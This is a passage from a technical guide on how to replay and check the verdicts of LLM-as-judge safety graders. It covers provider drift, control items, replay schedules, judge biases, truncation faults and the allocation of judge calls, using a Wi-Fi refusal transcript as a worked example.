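|---|---|---|
| L0 | A model name | The service during those particular hours |
| L1 | A version that the provider has pinned | The same weights, on servers and software that may change |
| L2 | A hash of the weights on the team's own hardware, with fixed software and batch-invariant kernels | The same judge, if the team has checked its stability under load |

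Most careful teams work at L1. Even at L1, changes in the serving infrastructure can cause "minor differences in observable behavior", according to Anthropic's documentation, which Zhu and Zhang quote.

Some providers return a system fingerprint, a short code for the configuration that handled the request. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes from OpenAI over two months in 2026, using one prompt and six model names. Each name, including those for dated versions, returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 19% of any name's replies. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface.

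A new fingerprint does not mean that the judge's behaviour has changed. In Zhu and Zhang's OpenAI replays, rankings matched 85.4% of the time when their fingerprints were the same and 88.4% when they were different. A constant fingerprint doesn't guarantee matching rankings either, since DeepSeek returned the same one throughout and its rankings still matched only 87.9% of the time. Mistral and Qwen returned no fingerprint. Fingerprints alone can't show whether a judge has changed, but they are worth logging because they may help date a change that other evidence reveals.

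Monitoring the model's output is more informative. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the prompt "x" to 189 model endpoints every hour for over four months and tracked the probabilities of the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, 34 of them in open-weight models. That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or about a 1.6% chance in a given week. They counted only large shifts, so smaller changes may be more common. No provider confirmed any of the changes, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware.

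They found none on 19 OpenAI endpoints, including the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for which Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 fingerprints. The two studies cover different months, but together they suggest that fingerprints change far more often than the model's behaviour does.

Behaviour can also differ between providers of the same model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends a fixed set of prompts every few hours and tests whether the distribution of replies has shifted. In November 2025, it detected a change in almost every check of Kimi K2 at the provider DeepInfra, but none at the service run by the model's developer. A month later it flagged a third provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. Replays should therefore go to the provider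 that returned the original verdict.

### Control items

Each of Leshin and colleagues' checks takes 800 short requests, too many for investigating one transcript. A team can instead replay a few control transcripts alongside it, using ones for which it already knows this judge's usual verdicts. If the judge changes during the test, the controls may reveal it.

Clear cases, such as a bare refusal that the judge always passes or a set of break-in instructions that it always fails, can expose a broken parser, a truncated prompt or a very different model, but they are poor at detecting small changes. For example, if an update shifts a one-word judge's scores by 0.4 in favour of "unsafe" at temperature 1, a transcript rated "unsafe" 50% of the time moves to 60%, while one rated "unsafe" 99% of the time moves only to 99.3%.

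Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, prove a stronger version of this for temperatures close to 0. A small change to the model is almost impossible to detect from the output if one token leads clearly, but even a tiny change can show if two tokens are tied. To find inputs with such ties, they send each candidate three times and keep those that produce more than one answer. The team can look for borderline controls in the same way, but it should then measure their usual rates with new replays, because it used the first three results to choose them.

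A borderline control still needs to be replayed repeatedly. If the judge's rate on it rises from the usual 50% to 80%, twenty replays have about an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. The tianpan.co blog post *The Eval Harness Whose Judge Model Was Upgraded Silently* compares control items to the solutions chemists use to recalibrate a pH meter, and likewise recommends including cases near the boundary.

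| Control items | What this suggests about the replays |
|---|---|
| All keep their usual rates | The judge probably did not change, so the team can add up the verdicts on the Wi-Fi transcript |
| Borderline controls shift, clear ones hold | The judge or its servers changed, so the periods need separate counts |
| Clear controls fail | There is a harness fault or a very different judge, so the test should stop |

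If the original verdict is weeks old, the judge may have changed before the first replay. To check, the team can resend a sample of ordinary and borderline transcripts from the original run as controls and compare the new verdicts with the old ones. If far more have changed than usually change between two runs on the same day, five "safe" replays of the Wi-Fi transcript would not show that the original "unsafe" was a sampling artifact, because the old judge may have returned "unsafe" every time.

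### A replay schedule

Spreading a fixed number of replays over more time windows gives more information. If the windows are independent, *w* windows with *m* replays in each have a total effective size of *wm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). The table applies this formula to twenty replays.

| Arrangement | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One burst of 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 4 windows of 5 | 14.3 | 6.7 |
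| 10 windows of 2 | 18.2 | 13.3 |
| 20 windows of 1 | 20 | 20 |

Single calls give the best estimate of *p*, but pairs also let the team compare verdicts from the same window. Ten windows of two are a reasonable compromise:

1. Choose two windows a day for five days, one at a busy hour and one at a quiet hour, at least two hours apart. Include the weekday and hour of the original verdict if possible.
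2. In each window, send the Wi-Fi transcript twice, a borderline control twice, and one clear "safe" and one clear "unsafe" control once each. Send them one at a time, in random order.
3. Follow the usual replay procedure for everything else.
4. Count the verdicts for each window before adding them up.

This takes 60 calls, 20 of them on the Wi-Fi transcript, and suits the second stage of the two-stage rule. For the first stage, the team can send five single replays two hours apart, which takes eight hours. If a release cannot wait that long, the team can send all five in a burst, but it should report the result as a reading from one moment.

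Several of Zhu and Zhang's eight design rules apply here. They recommend pinning the judge's version and then measuring its stability under normal load instead of assuming it. They also recommend running a pilot to show that a sound judge can meet a threshold before putting that threshold in a plan. In simulations, a sound judge should pass at least 90% of the time and a faulty one at most 10%. Their own 99% standard turned out to be out of reach in a pilot that cost about three yuan, which they ran only after nearly 53,000 request attempts.

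They also recommend measuring only what the conclusion needs, so a team that needs only a "safe" or "unsafe" verdict should not require identical justifications. They say software should reject any input it cannot read. In one of their runs, a scheduling check failed to recognise the run's identifiers and let two windows start 10.6 minutes apart instead of two hours, so they discarded all 618 calls.

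The report should show results by window or at least by day, because a total can hide a change. Here are two possible outcomes for the Wi-Fi transcript, with four replays a day:

| "Unsafe" verdicts | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 10 of 20 |
| Outcome B | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 10 of 20 |

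A borderline item would produce outcome A. In outcome B, the judge probably changed on Wednesday, especially if the borderline control shifted on the same day. A judge with a steady rate of 50% would return "unsafe" on all eight calls before Wednesday and "safe" on all eight after it only once in 65,536 tries. If the judge did change, the overall rate of 50% describes neither version, so the team should report eight out of eight before the change and none out of eight after it. If those last eight replays were independent, the present judge's recurrence rate is at most about 0.31.

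## Why a repeatable verdict can still be wrong

Suppose the controls hold steady all week and the judge returns "unsafe" for the Wi-Fi transcript in all twenty replays. The team now knows that the verdict is repeatable, but not whether the refusal is unsafe, because a program that ignored the transcript and always printed "unsafe" would also pass any replay test. Replays test only reliability, the degree to which repeated measurements agree, and not validity, which is whether a measurement captures what it is meant to measure.

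### Consistent judges with a bias

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgements from their 21 judges and looked for cases where the two properties come apart. They measured test-retest reliability as Krippendorff's alpha across repeated runs. To measure position bias, they showed each pair of answers in both orders and calculated:

position bias = |P(the first answer wins) − 0.5|

Position bias ranges from 0, for a judge with no preference for either position, to 0.5, for a judge that always picks the same one. On the MT-Bench comparisons, two very consistent judges each favoured one position. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability, 0.992, and also the largest bias, 0.192, which means one position won about 69% of the time.

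Norman and colleagues call this combination a paradox, but a steady lean towards one position is itself repeatable. They also write that the most reproducible judges are among the least valid, which is too strong as a general rule. Here are three judges on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct:

| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places | Verdicts that matched the correct label |
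|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 37% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2% | 96.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.878 | 16% | 86.8% |

The first two judges are equally repeatable but differ widely in accuracy. The third is less repeatable than Qwen but much more accurate. A judge's repeatability is therefore weak evidence of how often it is right.

Safety verdicts can also be repeatable but wrong. *Safer or Luckier?* ran 11 judges twice at temperature 0, and only Mistral's 8x7B model changed no votes. Another test in the paper paired each response with a copy that began "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" but was otherwise identical, including the harmful content. The right verdict was a tie, but the Mistral judge chose the apologetic copy as safer 40 percentage points more often than the original. For GPT-4 Turbo, the gap was 97 points.

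To detect such errors, a team needs to compare the judge with something outside it. Zhu argues that repeating one prompt measures only the noise in generating the answer, and that evaluating the judge itself requires either correct labels or varied wording. Using correct labels, Zhu found that Claude Haiku 4.5 credited science answers with 10.4% of the claims they lacked and missed only 0.1% of the claims they contained. Five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of the 85 errors. Zhu ran the judge once, so the study doesn't show that these errors recur, but they probably would, because they mostly go in one direction and cluster on a few lines.

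### Why voting can make an error worse

A majority vote makes verdicts more reliable by reducing random errors, but it makes them more valid only on items where the judge is usually right. If "safe" is the correct verdict for the WEP sentence under the rubric, but the judge returns "unsafe" on 70% of its calls, the majority of 11 calls will be wrong 92% of the time.

| Chance that one call is wrong | Majority of 3 calls is wrong | Majority of 11 calls is wrong |
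|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 1% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 55% | 57% | 63% |
| 70% | 78% | 92% |

The overall score can improve while the judge gets worse on difficult transcripts. Suppose the judge errs 10% of the time on 80 transcripts and 70% of the time on another 20. Single calls give about 22 wrong verdicts, 14 of them on the second group. Taking the majority of 11 votes on each transcript reduces the total to about 18, but nearly all of those are in the second group.

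Voting also makes these wrong verdicts look more reproducible. If the team replays the 70% item with five single calls, all five verdicts will be "unsafe" 17% of the time. If it replays the whole 11-call vote five times, all five results will be "unsafe" 67% of the time.

### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

Shergadwala tested the stability of AI judges' written justifications, which may seem to offer a check on their verdicts. Four judges, all at temperature 0, answered yes/no questions about 320 outputs from two simulated human-resources applications. Each judge graded every output 90 times. The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time on average, for both factual questions and questions of tone.

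Shergadwala's software compared the justifications by extracting the main number, quotation or assertion from each and grouping those with nearly the same meaning. Reasoning stability is the share of runs in the largest group.

| Question | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|
| Does the output contain a required phrase about areas for growth? | 99% |
| Does it mention at least two project examples? | 96% |
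| Does it avoid corporate jargon? | 76% |
| Does the vision statement feel action-oriented? | 35% |
| Is the word count 200 or less? | 19% |

The last row shows how a verdict can stay the same while its basis changes. The judges gave different word counts for the same text, such as 185 on one run and 192 on another. Both are under 200, so the answer was "yes" each time. If the text really had 205 words, counts like these would produce the same wrong answer on every replay. Shergadwala recommends using code to check anything it can, such as word counts and exact phrases.

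The low figures for tone are less worrying, because a judge that cites "lead" as an action word on one run and "transform" on the next may be right both times. The method also counts slightly different reasons as separate, because its threshold had to be strict enough to distinguish 155 from 156. The study measured stability, so it doesn't show how many verdicts were wrong.

In the Wi-Fi case, the team should read all twenty justifications. If they all identify the WEP sentence as the problem, that sentence is the likely cause. If some identify advice that appears nowhere in the transcript, the "unsafe" verdict has poor support even though it came back twenty times. Because a justification is only the judge's account of its verdict, a more direct test is to delete the sentence and replay the shortened transcript. If "unsafe" verdicts drop from five out of five to none, the sentence was responsible.

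### A fault that happened before the judge was called

Replays also can't reveal a fault that damaged the transcript before the harness stored it. Ballı (2026) gives a detailed example in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, a study of hallucination judges. Ballı had a model write one correct and one false answer about each of several hundred Turkish texts, then asked three judges which answer was faithful to the text. One judge, GLM, chose correctly 64% of the time in Turkish and 96% in English.

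The gap seemed reliable because it appeared with 50 items and persisted with 500. Ballı found a plausible explanation in GLM's training data, which is mostly Chinese and English. When a different model wrote the Turkish answers, GLM's accuracy rose from 61% to 100%, which seemed to show that the judge had trouble with one particular model's answers.

Ballı then read the first writer's answers and found that none was a proper false answer. About 81% were only the start of a polite opener, such as the Turkish for "Of course", and 12% were identical to the correct answer, so no judge could have told the two apart. The program called the first writer with the same function it used for the judges, which limited output to five tokens. That is enough for a judge to reply "A" or "B", but it cut the writer's answers off after a few words. The second writer's calls used separate code without the limit,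 and the English answers came from an existing benchmark. With a limit of 300 tokens for the first writer, GLM scored 100% on that writer's items too.

Replays would have repeated the fragments, and even comparing the stored answer with the judge's input would have shown a match, because the answers were already cut off when they were stored. In the Wi-Fi case, the team should also check why the evaluated system stopped writing. If its log shows that it reached the output limit, the refusal may be incomplete. Truncation can also produce a repeatable "safe" verdict, for example if the limit cuts an answer off after "I'm sorry, I can't help with that, but" and the rest would have explained how to break in.

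Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw outputs for each combination of model, language and prompt before calculating any statistics. This number comes from the same arithmetic as the number of replays needed to catch a rare verdict. For a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty output, a reader needs to read 13 if 30% are faulty and 44 if 10% are. Reading 20 outputs will find a fault that affects most outputs, but could easily miss one that affects only a few.

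### Follow-up tests that change one thing

Once a verdict proves repeatable, the team can look for its cause by changing one part of the frozen request at a time. Each changed version needs at least five replays, for the same reason a repair does. The table lists the implications for the Wi-Fi transcript, which the judge has so far called "unsafe" every time.

| Test | If the result changes | If it does not |
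|---|---|---|
| Inspect the input and the parsed reply | A cut transcript or misread reply explains the verdict, and the team should fix it and grade again | The judge received the whole answer and did return "unsafe" |
| Swap the order | The layout of the prompt influenced the verdict | The verdict does not depend on that layout |
| Reword the rubric without changing its meaning | The rubric doesn't settle how to treat the WEP sentence | The verdict does not depend on one particular phrase |
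| Use a different judge | The judges disagree, and someone has to find out which is right | A quirk of the first judge is less likely, but both may share a bias |
| Ask blinded human graders | If they say "safe", the judge made a repeatable error | If they say "unsafe", the judge was right and the evaluated system gave an unsafe answer |

Inspecting the input comes first because it requires no new calls and can make the other tests unnecessary.

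Swapping the order matters most for judges that compare two answers. The Wi-Fi grader reads only one answer, so the nearest equivalent is to change "safe or unsafe" in the rubric to "unsafe or safe".

A rewording must keep the same standard. For example, "help that the user could act on" could become "assistance the user could put to use". Adding a rule that allows general security advice would change the standard, so it counts as a repair. *Safer or Luckier?* suggests asking judges narrower questions about what a response contains, which would also be a repair. For this transcript, the question could be whether the answer describes a way into the neighbour's network.

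Changing the judge is more likely to change the verdict than rewording the prompt, at least in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026). In that study, three judges graded 141 safety items with five versions of the prompt, three temperatures and eight repeats. Disagreements between judges about particular items accounted for 44% of the variance in the verdicts, while prompt wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. Most of the disagreement came from a small group of borderline cases in which the judges differed over whether a refusal was adequate. Messing kept the rewordings mild, so wording may matter more in practice.

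Judges can also differ because one is stricter. In *The Instability of Safety*, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the same 35,005 responses as refusals, partial help or full help, and agreed on 89%. In two-thirds of the disagreements, Llama labelled the response a refusal and Claude labelled it partial or full help. If the Wi-Fi grader is stricter than a second judge, the second judge may well pass the transcript even when both are working correctly.

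Agreement between judges is also limited evidence that a verdict is right, because judges can share a bias. Nine of the 11 judges in *Safer or Luckier?* favoured responses with an added apology, so a second judge would often have confirmed the first one's mistake. The researchers also combined three judges, two of which had opposite position biases. The panel was less sensitive to such features than the individual judges generally were, but apologies and position still affected its votes. A second judge should at least come from a different model family.

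Human graders should see the same rubric as the judge, but not its verdict. The team can mix the transcript with ordinary refusals so that the graders don't know which one caused the concern. The team needs more than one grader, because individual judgements can be unreliable. In one of Messing's data sets, nine people judged whether responses favoured one country over another. Their individual judgements agreed only moderately (alpha = 0.38), but their combined judgement was much more reliable. In *Safer or Luckier?*, the judges matched the majority of three human annotators on only 62% to 71% of comparisons. Some of that gap may reflect different standards, because the annotators received detailed training and examples that the judges didn't. If the graders of the Wi-Fi transcript split evenly, neither verdict is clearly wrong, and whoever owns the rubric should decide what the rubric means.

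### The judge's failure or the system's

Replaying a stored output tests the judge. If human graders then confirm that the output is unsafe, the team has also shown that the evaluated system can produce an unsafe answer. To learn how often the system does so, the team needs new outputs.

*The Instability of Safety* shows how much those outputs can vary. Four open-weight models answered 876 harmful requests 20 times each, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the requests. Changing only the seed still gave mixed labels on 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0 and on 13% to 24% at temperature 1. The models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may vary less.

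These figures include some noise from the judge, which labelled each response only once. The study could isolate part of that noise because the models sometimes wrote exactly the same text on all five runs at temperature 0, so any difference between the labels on those texts had to come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 sets of identical responses from Llama 3.1 8B, but to 9 of 154 from Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge can therefore be much noisier on one system's answers than on another's.

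Suppose the system mentions WEP in 30% of its answers to the Wi-Fi question, and the judge fails every answer that mentions it and passes the rest. Five replays of the stored transcript, which mentions WEP, give five "unsafe" verdicts, and more replays would give the same result. A team that concluded the system always fails this test would report more than three times the true failure rate. Twenty new answers, each judged once, would give six "unsafe" verdicts on average. Six out of twenty has an exact 95% interval of 12% to 54%, so the team would still know the rate only roughly. A 30% rate can still be serious, because a user who asks five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one answer that mentions WEP.

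Real judges also vary, so the team has to decide how many new outputs to request and how often to judge each one. Let *m* be the number of outputs and *k* the number of judge calls on each. If all the calls are independent, the variance of the average "unsafe" rate is:

Var(mean) = *V*_output / *m* + *V*_judge / (*mk*)

*V*_output measures how much the judge's "unsafe" rate varies between outputs. *V*_judge measures how much its verdicts vary on the same output. Judging each output more times reduces only the *V*_judge term.

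Suppose the judge returns "unsafe" on 95% of calls for answers that mention WEP and on 5% of calls for the others. The average "unsafe" rate is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 32%. The output variance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.95 − 0.05)², or about 0.170, and the judge variance is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.048. The table shows four ways to allocate 20 judge calls.

| New outputs (*m*) | Judge calls on each (*k*) | Standard error of the "unsafe" rate |
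|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 42 percentage points |
| 4 | 5 | 21 |
| 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 20 | 1 | 10 |

With a fixed number of judge calls, the best estimate of the rate always comes from judging as many different outputs as possible once each. Repeated judging becomes worthwhile if outputs are expensive, as they are when the evaluated system is an agent that works for an hour. If an output costs *c*_output and a judge call costs *c*_judge, the most efficient number of calls per output is:

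*k* = √[(*V*_judge / *V*_output) × (*c*_output / *c*_judge)]

In this example, if an output costs ten times as much as a judge call, *k* ≈ 1.7, so two calls per output would be sensible. The team also needs at least two calls on some outputs to estimate the judge variance.

The team should exclude the original Wi-Fi transcript from this sample because they chose it for its odd verdict. However many outputs they collect, the average will approach 32%, the rate at which the judge returns "unsafe", while the share of answers that mention WEP is 30%. The team can detect that difference only by comparing the verdicts with human labels.

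### When a changing vote is the right response

*Safer or Luckier?* argues that an inconsistent judge may not be a bad one, because a vote changes at temperature 0 only if the judge gave the two choices nearly equal scores, and those scores may correctly show that the responses are about equally safe. Rerunning the judges changed up to 5.7% of their votes, but the changes mostly cancelled out, so no model's overall win rate moved by more than 0.6 percentage points.

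A judge that rated two responses as equally safe could have declared a tie instead of changing its vote between runs. Nearly equal scores can also mean that the judge can't identify the safer response, even though a human expert could.

Messing's results support a more modest version of the argument, in which unstable verdicts mark items that deserve a closer look. On 50 items with human labels, the judges tended to agree less with the human majority on items whose verdicts varied more across prompts, judges and temperatures (a correlation of −0.68). This variation came from more than replays, so it is only indirect evidence about a single judge whose verdict changes between replays.

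Even if a changing vote is an accurate signal, a pass/fail gate has to do something with it. A comparison between two models can absorb near-ties because they favour each side about equally. A gate that blocks a release over one "unsafe" verdict has no such balance. If the judge returns "unsafe" for the Wi-Fi transcript on 40% of its calls, the outcome depends mostly on the rule the team has chosen:

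| Rule for failing the transcript | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|
| One call returns "unsafe" | 40% |
| Most of five calls return "unsafe" | 32% |
| Any of five calls returns "unsafe" | 92% |
| All five calls return "unsafe" | 1% |

The judge behaves identically in all four rows. The choice between them depends on how harmful a missed failure would be compared with a false alarm, which the judge can't determine. As a third outcome, a gate can send a transcript with mixed verdicts to a person, who may decide that the WEP sentence is harmless or that the rubric needs a rule about it. Either decision will be more useful than calling the judge a sixth time.
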